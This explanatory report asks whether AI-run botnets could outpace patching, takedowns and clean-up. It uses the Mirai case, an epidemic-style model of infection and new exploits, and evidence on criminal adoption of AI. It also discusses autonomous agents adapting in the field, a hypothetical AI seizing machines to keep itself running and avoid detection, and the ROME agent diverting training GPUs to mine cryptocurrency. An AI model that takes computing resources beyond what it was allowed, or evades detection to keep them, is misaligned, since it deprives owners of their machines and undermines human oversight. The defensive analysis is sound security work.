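# Could an AI-run botnet outpace the patching, takedowns and clean-up that have kept botnets in check?

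## What botnets are and how they have been contained

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers or other devices (the bots) controlled by one operator. The US Justice Department's definition adds that the operator acts without the knowledge or permission of the machines' owners. This is much of the reason botnets are hard to contain, since the owner of an infected camera or router usually sees nothing wrong with it. Hackers were already taking over computers in large numbers around 2000, according to Bruce Schneier's *Botnets* (Schneier on Security), and botnets have been part of online crime ever since.

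Defenders have never got rid of botnets, but they have kept them within limits. When a botnet is discovered, software makers patch the flaw that let the operator infect machines. Network companies and police cut the operator off from the bots, and owners or their internet providers clean the machines. Then somebody builds another botnet and the work starts again. This repeated sequence is the containment cycle. It has worked against human operators, who tend to be slow to recover from a setback, but an operator using AI might recover quickly.

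### How a botnet works

An operator first needs a way into other people's machines. This is often an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A one-day flaw is public and often has a patch, but many machines still lack it.

Many botnets need neither. Some malware tries factory-set passwords that owners never changed. Emotet, a botnet with 1.6 million infected systems when police took it down in January 2021, spread by deceiving people. According to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, by Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who worked on several botnet takedowns, the malware copied a victim's inbox and contact list, then sent infected messages in the victim's name. Later versions replied to email threads that the victim had not yet answered.

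A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It creates a botnet only if its copies take orders from an operator. The channel that carries those orders is called command and control. In the simplest design, every bot connects to one server. This is easy to run, but anyone who disables the server cuts the operator off from the whole botnet. Operators can reduce this weakness by having the bots look up a domain name, which the operators can point at a new server if they lose the old one. They can also do without a central server and have the bots pass orders to each other, which is called peer-to-peer.

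The operator then needs an income, and Schneier lists several sources. In click fraud, the bots visit a web page that the operator owns and click on its advertisements. Spammers use botnets to spread their messages across many computers, because mail filters look for computers that send millions of messages. Bots can also guess passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Some operators sell proxy services, which route a customer's traffic through hijacked home connections so that it seems to come from an ordinary household.

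Botnets most often make headlines for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of bots flood a target's connection until real visitors cannot get through. Operators use these attacks to extort money or hire them out. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that in 2016 the author of the Mirai botnet rented out parts of it from $5,000 a week. That year, someone using another name, which Krebs links to the Mirai author, offered attacks at $100 per five minutes and demanded 10 bitcoins (then about $5,000) from a hosting company to leave it alone.

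### The containment cycle in one case: Mirai

Mirai is a good case because researchers measured it closely. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked it for seven months, chiefly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its scans, which carried a recognisable fingerprint. Bursztein, one of the team, explains in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that Mirai was both a worm, which found and infected devices by itself, and a botnet, in which central servers sent those devices their targets.

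The Mirai botnet began scanning from a single address on 1 August 2016. It targeted cheap connected devices, mostly home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. Each bot probed random internet addresses and tried a few logins from a list of 62 common factory defaults. When one worked, the bot reported the device to a server, and a separate program installed the malware. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning. There were 11,000 infections after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The number doubled about every 75 minutes at first, which is slow for a worm. Antonakakis and colleagues give doubling times of 37 minutes for Code Red and nine for Blaster, two worms of the early 2000s. In September the botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices.

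The first public reports of Mirai appeared only at the end of August, and few people paid attention until the attacks. On 21 September Mirai hit Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, the largest attack the site had ever received, and the site stayed offline for nearly four days.

**Cutting off the operator.** The first effective action against Mirai came from one of its victims, Robert Coelho, whose company, ProxyPipe, protected servers for the game Minecraft. Mirai had knocked ProxyPipe offline for most of a day. Coelho traced the control server to a hosting company in Ukraine, which ignored him. He then complained to each internet provider in the chain connecting the host to the internet, until the fifth, Telia Sonera, cut the server off. Many bots could no longer receive orders, and by Coelho's account the attacks shrank to 80 gigabits per second, which ProxyPipe could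 absorb. Mirai's author told Coelho that nobody had done this to his control server before. But the devices were still infected, and the author still controlled some of them. KrebsOnSecurity confirmed that Mirai was attacking another Minecraft server until 30 September.

In a takedown, companies and police work together to seize or disable a botnet's servers, domains or accounts, and sometimes make arrests. Takedowns remain routine. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes one in November 2026 by Europol and nine countries against three malware networks.

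Defenders may also redirect the bots to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, so that the bots no longer reach the operator. This is harder against a peer-to-peer botnet, which has no central server to replace, but it is still possible. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes a sinkhole operation that used the botnet's own peer-to-peer design to cut off more than 15,000 machines. A sinkhole still leaves the malware on the infected machines, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning them as a longer task that was only beginning.

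Clean-up removes malware from infected devices. Rebooting a device erased Mirai, which lived only in working memory, but the device still had its factory password and other bots were still scanning for targets. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) cited experts who said that a rebooted device could be infected again within minutes. The official US advice (CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*) was therefore to disconnect the device, reboot it, change the password and only then reconnect it. Re-infection can undo clean-up entirely if nobody closes the original way in.

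Internet providers had more success than individual owners could have had. Mirai's author complained on 30 September that his bots had fallen from 380,000 to about 300,000 because providers were "cleaning up their act". His figures are higher than the estimates by Antonakakis and colleagues, but both show a decline. Between 21 September and the end of February, infections fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, about 90% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT and about 80% at Claro. The researchers did not observe what the providers did, but they infer from the size of these drops that some had probably acted.

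**Patching.** A patch reduces the number of machines that a botnet's operator can infect or reinfect. The clearest example from Mirai began on 26 November, when a new variant started exploiting a flaw in home routers. It knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them, and Mirai infections worldwide reached their peak of 600,000. Deutsche Telekom quickly patched its customers' routers through automatic updates. By 10 December, the European networks that had risen sharply in the list of infected providers had dropped back down. Most of the other devices Mirai infected could not be updated automatically, and Schneier expected them to stay vulnerable until their owners threw them away.

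By the end of February 2017 about 100,000 infections remained. The steps had been taken in no clear order and against more than one operator. Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016, apparently because investigators were getting close, and others used it to start their own botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, so disabling one group left the other 32 running.

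Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty only in December 2017, and after sentencing they went on helping the FBI with other cases, according to *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska. Two of them had also been involved in a second botnet, which captured more than 100,000 devices, mainly in the United States, between December 2016 and February 2017. They used it for click fraud. Containment left Mirai smaller and split among more operators, and some of the people who ran it went to prison or cooperated with the authorities, but ten years on, its bots still scan the internet for new victims.

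### What it would mean to break containment

These measures worked at very different speeds. Telia Sonera cut off the control server within about a week of the attack on Krebs's site. The router patch took about two weeks to show its full effect. The number of infected devices took five months to fall to 100,000, and the guilty pleas came more than a year after the first infections. Each delay gives an operator time to find another flaw, move to another server or recapture the cleaned machines.

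Recent AI systems might do such work. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can write and analyse text, including computer code. An agent is a language model that can use tools to take an action, look at the result and choose the next action without a person directing each step. An AI operator is an agent that runs a botnet itself, whether for a person or for its own ends. It could rely on an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and run without the maker's permission or supervision. No company could then notice the misuse and close the account.

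An operator that adapted quickly would not necessarily break containment, even if containment works because operators adapt slowly. The old exploit no longer works on a patched router, however quickly the operator reacts, and an operator in custody cannot react at all. Defenders may also get faster.

Mirai's variants give some early but mixed evidence on whether changing malware helps a botnet grow. One of the 33 groups changed its malware very rapidly, adding several new passwords, yet ranked only 19th by the number of lookups its domains received, a rough guide to size. The group with the most lookups showed no sign of changing its malware. But the single router exploit helped Mirai reach its peak within days. Frequent small changes seem to have mattered much less than one new way to infect machines that nobody else had captured.

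"Break" could also mean three quite different things.

- **Botnets that last longer.** The operator keeps control through takedowns that would have finished an earlier botnet. This can happen without AI and without great size. Sality had been active since at least 2003 when authorities disrupted it in 2026.
- **Botnets that grow larger.** The operator captures more machines before defenders respond, or finds ways into kinds of machine that earlier botnets could not reach. A botnet like this might survive only a few weeks and still do a great deal of damage.
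- **Botnets that cannot be removed at all.** No combination of patching, takedowns and clean-up that defenders could realistically carry out would finish the botnet off.

The last of these claims is by far the strongest and needs its own evidence. The nearest precedent is probably WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on computers around the world in 2017. Hutchins triggered a built-in switch that stopped the encryption, but he reports that copies of the worm are still spreading. Those copies do not form a botnet because nobody commands them. For a botnet to be impossible to remove, its operators would have to keep both the infections and their control over the infected computers, and takedowns are designed to cut off that control.

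Some researchers expect AI to change the contest between botnets and defenders. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that works out a new attack for each machine it meets, and argues that patching a fixed list of flaws will no longer be enough to stop such malware. Many practitioners are unconvinced. Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that attackers automated their work decades ago, that few of them use AI, and that basic security still decides who gets hurt. These views are partly compatible, because the researchers are describing what the technology can do in a test network and Hutchins is describing what criminals do now. The two sides disagree about how long criminals will lag behind the research, and whether the old defences would still hold if they caught up.

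## A simple model of the race between infection and removal

Whether an operator can outrun defenders depends on how fast the malware spreads, how fast defenders clean and patch machines, and how often the operator finds a new way in. A small mathematical model helps to separate these rates. Researchers have borrowed such models from the study of infectious disease since 1991, when Kephart and White applied one to computer viruses. The version here includes a rate for new exploits, because an operator using AI would probably differ most from a human one in how often it finds them.

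### The equations and the threshold

Take all the machines that the operator could ever hope to infect. At any moment a fraction s of them are vulnerable, a fraction i are infected and a fraction p are patched, and the three fractions add up to 1. They change as follows:

di/dt = βsi − γi

ds/dt = −βsi − μs + νp + γi

dp/dt = μs − νp

The left-hand sides are speeds of change, so di/dt is the daily change in the infected fraction. The right-hand sides contain four daily rates:

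- β (beta) is the infection rate, the number of machines that one bot would capture per day if all the others were vulnerable. When only a fraction s are vulnerable, it captures βs.
- γ (gamma) is the clean-up rate. At γ = 0.1, a machine stays infected for ten days on average. It then becomes vulnerable again.
- μ (mu) is the patching rate, the share of vulnerable machines that owners patch per day.
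- ν (nu) is the reopening rate, the share of patched machines that become vulnerable again each day because the operator has a new exploit.

"Patched" therefore means safe from every exploit that the operator has at the moment. An operator who adapts faster mainly raises ν.

To find out whether an infection can take hold, we start with no infected machines, so s + p = 1. Each day, patching moves a fraction μs of all machines out of the vulnerable group, and new exploits move a fraction νp back into it. These flows balance when μs = νp, so the vulnerable fraction settles at ν/(μ+ν).

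Now infect one machine. It captures β × ν/(μ+ν) others per day and stays infected for 1/γ days on average. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number R, the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before somebody cleans it:

R = (β/γ) × ν/(μ+ν)

The botnet grows if R is above 1, at an initial rate of r = γ(R − 1) per day, and dies out if R is below 1. Without new exploits, ν and R are both zero however fast the malware spreads, because owners eventually patch every machine. R depends on the rates of patching and new exploits only through their ratio, so an operator who finds exploits ten times as often does not raise R if owners also patch ten times as fast.

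### A worked example

Let β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 per day. These values are illustrative and do not come from any real botnet. Then β/γ = 5, so the botnet dies out if fewer than a fifth of the machines are vulnerable.

Suppose owners patch half of the vulnerable machines within 55 days, roughly the pace at which organisations have fixed serious flaws. Then μ is ln 2/55, or about 0.0126. If the operator finds one new exploit a year, ν is 1/365 and about 18% of machines are vulnerable. R is about 0.89, so the botnet dies out. If the operator finds a new exploit every 30 days, while the malware's infection rate and the defenders' work stay the same, 73% of machines are vulnerable. R is then about 3.6, and the botnet spreads.

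Faster patching can undo this. If owners patch half of the machines within five days, R falls back to about 0.97 even with monthly exploits. The number of machines each exploit reopens also matters. If each one reopens only a fifth of the patched machines, ν is a fifth as large.

| New exploits | R, half patched in 55 days | R, half patched in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| One a month | 3.6 | 0.97 |
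| One a month, each reopening a fifth of patched machines | 1.7 | 0.23 |

The break-even point, R = 1, comes when ν is a quarter of μ, which means one full exploit every 317 days under slow patching and every 29 days under fast patching.

The difference between 0.89 and 3.6 is more informative than the fact that 0.89 is below 1. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the race between patches and exploits and assumes, based on an earlier measurement, that owners take about 100 days to install half of the patches. With that figure, even one exploit a year gives an R of about 1.4.

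Setting the three equations to zero shows that, above the threshold, the infected fraction settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 72% for monthly exploits and slow patching. This assumes that cleaned machines remain open to the same exploit. If whoever cleans a machine also patches it, the botnet still spreads, because R describes the start of an outbreak and stays the same, but the infected fraction settles at 18%, a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

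### Takedowns as sudden losses

A takedown does not fit into a daily rate, since it removes a large share of the bots at once. Suppose the operator loses a share d of the botnet and the remaining bots keep spreading at a growth rate r. The botnet has to multiply by 1/(1−d) to regain its old size, which takes

ln(1/(1−d))/r days.

A botnet that loses 99% of its machines takes 46 days to regrow to its former size at r = 0.1 and 11.5 days at r = 0.4. In the worked example, r = 0.1 corresponds to an R of 2, and r = 0.4 is the fastest possible growth rate, which occurs when all other machines are vulnerable.

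The operator benefits because recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a takedown shrinks the botnet. A takedown that removes 99.9% of the bots instead of 99% leaves a tenth as many survivors but adds only 23 days to the recovery at r = 0.1, and about six days at r = 0.4. Defenders could repeat the takedown, but to make the faster botnet shrink, they would have to remove 99% of it more often than once every 11.5 days.

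The formula also shows two ways a takedown can be final. If R is below 1, r is negative and the surviving bots die out. A takedown is also final if the operator loses every bot, or is arrested and nobody takes over, because the operator then controls no bots from which the botnet could regrow. Neither condition held when Mirai's author lost his control server.

### How quickly defenders have to react

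The botnet in the example spreads slowly compared with Mirai, whose early doubling time of 75 minutes implies a β of at least 13 per day. Replacing the example's β of 0.5 with 13 raises the lowest R in the slow-patching column from 0.89 to more than 20. At such speeds, patching that takes weeks has almost no effect on the first outbreak, and the outcome depends on whether defenders can react within minutes or hours.

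In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) modelled the growth of Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 2001. They used only the first of the three equations, leaving out clean-up, patching and new exploits. From the data, they estimated 1.8 new infections per bot per hour at the start. They also calculated that a worm whose author had listed the vulnerable machines in advance could infect nearly all of them in tens of seconds, too fast for any human response. That estimate proved too cautious when Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated such a worm in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, where it reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

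In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to estimate how fast an automatic defence would have to be. They modelled a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each bot probing ten random addresses per second. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95 out of 100 runs, it infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours. They compared two defences and at first assumed that every machine on the internet used them.

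One defence was a blacklist, with defenders blocking all traffic from each address they knew to be infected. This worked only if they blocked each bot within 20 minutes of its infection. With 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, a bot making ten probes a second needs about 20 minutes to find a victim. If defenders block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so R stays below the threshold of 1.

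The other defence was filtering, which blocks any traffic that contains a pattern typical of the worm. One observed infection is enough to recognise all later ones, so defenders had two hours to respond. But this advantage depends on every copy of the worm looking the same. Polymorphic code changes its form from copy to copy while its function stays the same, so each copy might need its own filter. Moore and colleagues note that filtering would then do no better than a blacklist.

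Faster worms left defenders much less time to start filtering, just two minutes at 1,000 probes per second. When Moore and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone takes part in the filtering, reacting quickly was no longer enough. With filters at the 100 largest internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines, a worm making 100 probes per second still infected at least 18% of those machines within a day. Even filters that reacted in under a second didn't prevent this, because the worm spread through the few unfiltered paths.

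Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, were somewhat more hopeful about automatic patching. In their model, the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate, so a modest change in the speed of either the worm or the patching can greatly change the number of infections. They concluded that automatic patching was feasible if something limited how fast infected machines could scan.

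Worms could therefore outrun human defenders long before AI. Defenders caught up afterwards because the worm's exploit stayed the same. When Code Red started spreading again on 1 August 2001, 13 days after its first outbreak, each bot infected only about 0.7 others per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. In the model, this is the effect of μ when ν is zero. They also warned that an author who could update a worm might not have to start again, because a few thousand surviving copies would be enough to spread quickly with a new exploit. An operator with a steady supply of exploits could do this after every round of patching.

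### Models in which the attacker adapts

Recent work has added some of this adaptation. The model in *Internet malware propagation* (Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) is probably the closest to the three equations. In it, patched and cleaned devices gradually become vulnerable again as the malware evolves. Its threshold has the same general form, with an extra delay between when a device is infected and when it starts infecting others. A 10% increase in the two rates at which devices lose their protection raises the threshold quantity by about 4.5%, nearly as much as the 5% rise from a 10% increase in the infection rate.

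Ghosh and Kumar also compared patching with clean-up in a simulated population of a billion devices. Without either, the number of infected devices peaked at about 800 million. Patching a tenth of vulnerable devices per day still left it in the hundreds of millions, while cleaning a tenth of infected devices per day kept it in the hundreds of thousands. With both, it stayed below 150 devices. Clean-up's advantage was larger when the malware spread fast. The parameters are illustrative, so the ranking may not hold for a real botnet, but the result suggests that clean-up deserves more attention in a discussion that is mostly about patches.

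In that model, protection is lost at a fixed rate, whatever defenders do. A real operator would choose how hard to look for exploits. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats this as a game in which the defender first commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. An exploit that is technically possible may not be worth finding if the defender is likely to find it first or to repair the damage soon. Fast repair would then lower ν as well as raising γ. AI could raise ν by making exploits easier to find.

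A constant μ leaves out the fact that defenders' staff can handle only so many flaws at a time, so a flood of new ones slows the patching of each. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue, in which defenders have to discover each flaw and then patch it in turn while the number of attackers using it grows. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if that growth rate is lower than both the defenders' rate of discovery and their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. Otherwise the average is infinite, because a few flaws with very long delays attract enormous numbers of attacks.

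If AI speeds up both sides equally, multiplying all four rates in the simple model by the same number, R does not change, although a botnet above the threshold grows faster. Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which equal improvements in attack and defence end with the attackers ahead, probably because the rate at which attackers leave is subtracted from the rate at which they join. If attackers join at a rate of 3 and leave at a rate of 2, their number grows at a rate of 1, and doubling only the joining rate raises this to 4. Doubling the defenders' rate of discovery only doubles it. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that equal automation can raise the rate of successful exploits more than proportionally.

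Equal progress could also favour attackers simply because AI may not speed up every step of the defence. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of Lohn and Jackson's modelling, estimates that if both exploits and patches took no time to write, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than today, because owners would still take as long to install the patches.

These results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested against an adaptive botnet. In an alternative version by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, so the expected number of attacks stays finite however slow the defenders are. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), which models AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, uses synthetic data and leaves adversarial behaviour to future work. Xu, Lu and colleagues had already worked out, in *Adaptive Epidemic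 Dynamics in Networks* (2013), how a defender who does not know the infection rate can still contain an outbreak by watching it and adjusting. But *Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2020) described the speed of adaptation as still needing systematic study.

### Where the model fails

In the equations, new exploits make a few machines vulnerable again every day, but a real exploit may do this to a great many at once. If one makes every machine in the worked example vulnerable when only a few are infected, the botnet grows until patching has brought the vulnerable fraction down to a fifth. With fast patching this takes about 12 days, and the botnet grows between five- and sixfold. With slow patching it takes about 128 days, long enough for a single bot to infect most of the population. So even with an R of 0.89, there could be a very large outbreak after each yearly exploit.

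The formula for R assumes that exploits arrive at random times. If they instead reopen every machine at fixed intervals, the two values just below 1 in the table rise to about 1.1 and 1.2.

R also depends on which machines each exploit reaches. The table's value of 1.7 assumes that each exploit reopens a different random fifth of the patched machines. If every exploit works on the same fifth, such as one manufacturer's routers, the other patched machines stay safe and R is only about 0.73. An AI operator who finds many exploits for the same kind of device would gain much less than one who finds ways into new kinds. This fits the evidence from Mirai's variants.

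The model also assumes that every bot can reach every machine equally easily. *Characterizing the Power of Moving Target Defense via Cyber Epidemic Dynamics* (2014) describes this as the extreme case, in which any computer can attack any other. Real networks have firewalls and private sections. Code Red II, a separate worm from Code Red, mostly probed addresses close to the infected machine, which helped it spread inside an organisation once it was past the firewall. Staniford and colleagues found this local spread much harder to model. A single value of R can therefore hide the fact that a worm is spreading fast in some places and not at all in others.

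Patching is uneven in a similar way. With a constant μ, the number of unpatched machines halves at regular intervals until almost none are left. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that fix times were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few flaws stayed open far longer than a constant rate would predict. If installation is just as uneven, and some owners never install patches, a botnet could survive on neglected machines even when the average R is well below 1.

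Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads, particularly at the start. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a worm like Code Red infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but in the fastest 5% of outbreaks it infected more than 80%. Defenders who plan for the average outbreak will therefore fail fairly often.

Finally, spread isn't always exponential. The first version of Code Red grew only linearly because a programming mistake made all its copies try the same addresses. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) also found roughly linear growth in a laboratory test of an infection passing between AI agents, as fewer uninfected agents remained. If a takedown removed 99% of a botnet that had grown from one machine to 100,000, the botnet would need 99% of its original building time to recover with linear growth, but only 40% with exponential growth.

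## Why botnet operators have adapted slowly

In the model, an operator who finds an exploit every month instead of every year can make a shrinking botnet grow. Criminals could have tried this long ago by hiring more people to look for exploits, but they mostly haven't. Whether AI would change this depends on what has held them back.

Operators have been slow mainly at adding new ways into machines. Their malware can spread very fast. The number of machines infected by SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to MalwareTech. Some operators, such as Kimwolf's, also replace lost servers quickly. But Mirai had been spreading for almost four months before a variant used the router exploit. In the model's terms, β has been high for decades, while ν seems to have stayed low.

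Botnet operators may have adapted slowly for three reasons. Skilled people are scarce and expensive, most criminals already earn enough with their current methods, and any change to a working botnet can break it or expose its operator. All three are probably true to some extent, but AI would affect them very differently.

### Scarce and costly labour

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) compares cybercrime to a collection of small start-ups. These criminal businesses have no outside investors to pay for research, and they lose skilled people to arrests and legitimate technology jobs. Criminals therefore rarely develop new kinds of exploit and mostly copy those developed by university researchers, security companies and governments.

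Much of the remaining work is dull. Somebody has to keep the servers running, deal with customers and turn the proceeds into usable money, while police and hosting companies try to stop them. Hughes and colleagues call the difficulty of automating these chores a key barrier to growth. They also cite earlier research that found that many workers in crime-for-hire businesses were underpaid, bored and overworked.

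AI agents could take over both kinds of work. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. If a shortage of labour has kept botnets from adapting faster, they should speed up once cheap agents can do the work well enough.

But it matters which labour is scarce. Hughes and colleagues found that a lack of programming skill wasn't holding most criminals back, since they buy or copy ready-made scripts. Language models mainly helped people who could already program. An easy source of new exploits would matter much more, because it would raise ν directly. In forum posts up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible accounts of anyone finding new flaws with a language model. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*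 that, by September 2026, hackers were trying out agents for this purpose. Sabin also describes a worm, built with AI help by researchers at the company Calif, that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking.

### Enough money from existing methods

An operator whose botnet pays well has little reason to change it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Outpace Attackers in AI Adoption* reports a talk in which security researcher Robert McArdle used a few rules of cybercrime to explain why criminals have made limited use of AI. The first is that criminals want an easy life, and the second concerns return on investment.

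*Beyond the Hype*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that criminals will keep experimenting with AI agents but are unlikely to adopt them widely unless existing methods become much less profitable. Profit, rather than new technology, also drove major changes in ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Gangs moved from individuals to organisations that could afford larger ransoms, divided the work among specialists and took payment in cryptocurrency.

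If operators have adapted slowly because they had little incentive to, AI might change little. It would make adapting easier, but operators who see no need to adapt still won't. Takedowns and patches that cut deeply into profits could create that need. They would meet RUSI's condition, so defenders' success could push criminals towards AI.

Competition could have the same effect. Botnet operators fight over the same vulnerable machines, and Hughes and colleagues expect automation to intensify that fight. If one operator used agents to capture machines first, the others might have to do the same or lose their income.

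### The risk of changing a working botnet

Changes to a botnet can go badly wrong. One Mirai variant knocked Deutsche Telekom's routers offline, and the company soon patched them. An operator who had captured the same routers without disrupting them might have kept them for much longer. Switching to new servers and suppliers also gives investigators more to trace.

Some criminals are wary of relying on AI. One forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues hesitated to launch an AI-related attack without knowing how well it worked outside tests. Another warned that code written quickly with AI would cause trouble later, because its owner wouldn't understand it.

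AI could make changes to a botnet less risky by letting the operator test them first on copies of the target devices. It could also make them riskier, since language models make mistakes that an unskilled operator may not notice. The designer of one recent botnet seems to have allowed for such mistakes. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, from August 2026, describes a peer-to-peer botnet whose controller sends information about the bots to a language model and turns some of the replies into proposed actions. A few minor actions, such as logging, can run automatically, but the operator has to approve anything with a larger effect. The AI may save the operator a lot of work, but the botnet can make major changes only as fast as the operator approves them.

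### Hutchins's case

In September 2026, Marcus Hutchins argued in detail that AI has changed little about how criminals work. He based this partly on more than a decade of analysing criminals' servers and on his access to the source code of some of the largest operations.

He points out that automated attacks are decades old. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about 10% of the internet in under a day. An empty server connected to the internet today will probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts per day. So he looks for gaps in criminals' existing automation and asks whether AI would fill them.

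Hutchins finds the main gap in attacks on companies. Getting into the first machine is often automated, but attackers usually move through the rest of the network manually. He thinks a fairly simple script could do this in most networks. He says criminals haven't bothered to write one because "they're winning consistently already". This incentive explanation implies that better technology alone won't change much.

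Criminals can also pay for services that do work they lack the skills to do themselves. Hutchins lists services that supply malware, spam, phishing, stolen access to company networks and polymorphic code. He says almost all of them are cheaper and work much better than building and maintaining the same thing with AI. If he is right, the labour shortage is less severe than it looks, because one specialist can serve many operators.

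Hutchins supports the point about cost with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simulated corporate network that was deliberately vulnerable and had nobody defending it. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Hutchins puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that.

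The comparison is less convincing for botnets. The success rate was still rising as the institute allowed the model to do more work, so the price may not hold for long. More importantly, a price that is too high for one break-in might be low for a botnet, because the operator pays for a new exploit once and can then use it on every machine that has the flaw. If an exploit cost $42,000 and captured 100,000 devices, each device would cost 42 cents. At $5,000 a week, the starting price for renting part of Mirai, one customer would cover the cost in less than nine weeks. These figures are only illustrative, because finding an exploit is a different task from the one the institute tested.

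Hutchins also argues that publicity makes AI attacks look more common than they are. PromptLock was a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack, but technology news sites spent weeks covering it as the first AI-powered ransomware. He accepts that attackers are getting faster. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after first breaking in to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. But this time had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Hutchins sees little evidence that AI explains the more recent decline.

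Hughes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different evidence, a large archive of criminal forums. They found 97,895 discussions related to AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one author went through more than 20,000 others. They found no market for AI services that run botnets, set up servers or spread infections. Forum members usually sell such tools or write guides to them once they work, so the absence suggests few people were using them successfully.

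However, the forums cover mainly the lower levels of cybercrime, and an established operator with a working AI system might keep quiet about it. The data also end before most of the AI incidents of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes a busy criminal market in AI, with stolen ChatGPT accounts from 10 cents and an AI call centre that works in 25 languages. This partly fits the findings of Hughes and colleagues, who also saw people reselling accounts and using AI for fraud. Criminals will evidently buy AI to help them deceive people, but that is little evidence of whether they would let it run a botnet.

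### Adapting in the field

Most of the automation that Hutchins describes, including WannaCry, repeats a fixed attack. Ordinary malware gains no new abilities until an operator sends an update, so it fails wherever defenders have learned to block it. An autonomous agent could detect the failure, work out why it happened and try something else, then pass on whatever worked to its other copies. Almost no earlier malware could do this, and the long history of fast worms is not evidence that agents couldn't.

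Hutchins has a partial answer. He regards the flaws that AI finds as variations on mistakes that researchers have already documented, and points out that an attacker with a zero-day still has to act inside the victim's network, where defenders can detect the attack. The argument is good when applied to companies that monitor their computers, but much weaker for home routers and cameras, which usually nobody monitors.

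Adapting in the field is also risky for the agent. If it makes a mistake while rewriting its own tools on a captured machine, defenders may discover the whole operation. Larger changes, such as retraining the underlying model, require a lot of computing power and are harder to hide. A criminal can avoid most of these problems by using AI to develop and test changes on private computers and then sending the finished update to the bots, so it might be best if agents in the field didn't adapt at all.

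An AI-assisted botnet could therefore adapt quickly even if its bots stayed as simple as Mirai's. The operator would still need a working channel to send the updates, and a takedown could cut that channel. An agent with no operator would have to risk changing itself or carry on with the abilities it had.

### An AI with its own use for machines

Criminals' incentives are a poor guide to how an AI acting for itself would behave. A criminal may stop improving a botnet once it brings in enough money, but an AI that needed computing power for a task, or to keep itself running, might have no such stopping point. It also wouldn't fear prison, although it might have reason to avoid detection if detection meant losing its machines.

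There is some evidence that agents can start looking for computing power without being told to. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes ROME, an agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, which tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training. It used graphics processors set aside for the training, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, and the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged the activity. The incident shows that an agent can find a use for other people's machines that nobody gave it. It doesn't show that ROME wanted to survive, and ROME diverted hardware already within its reach rather than building a botnet.

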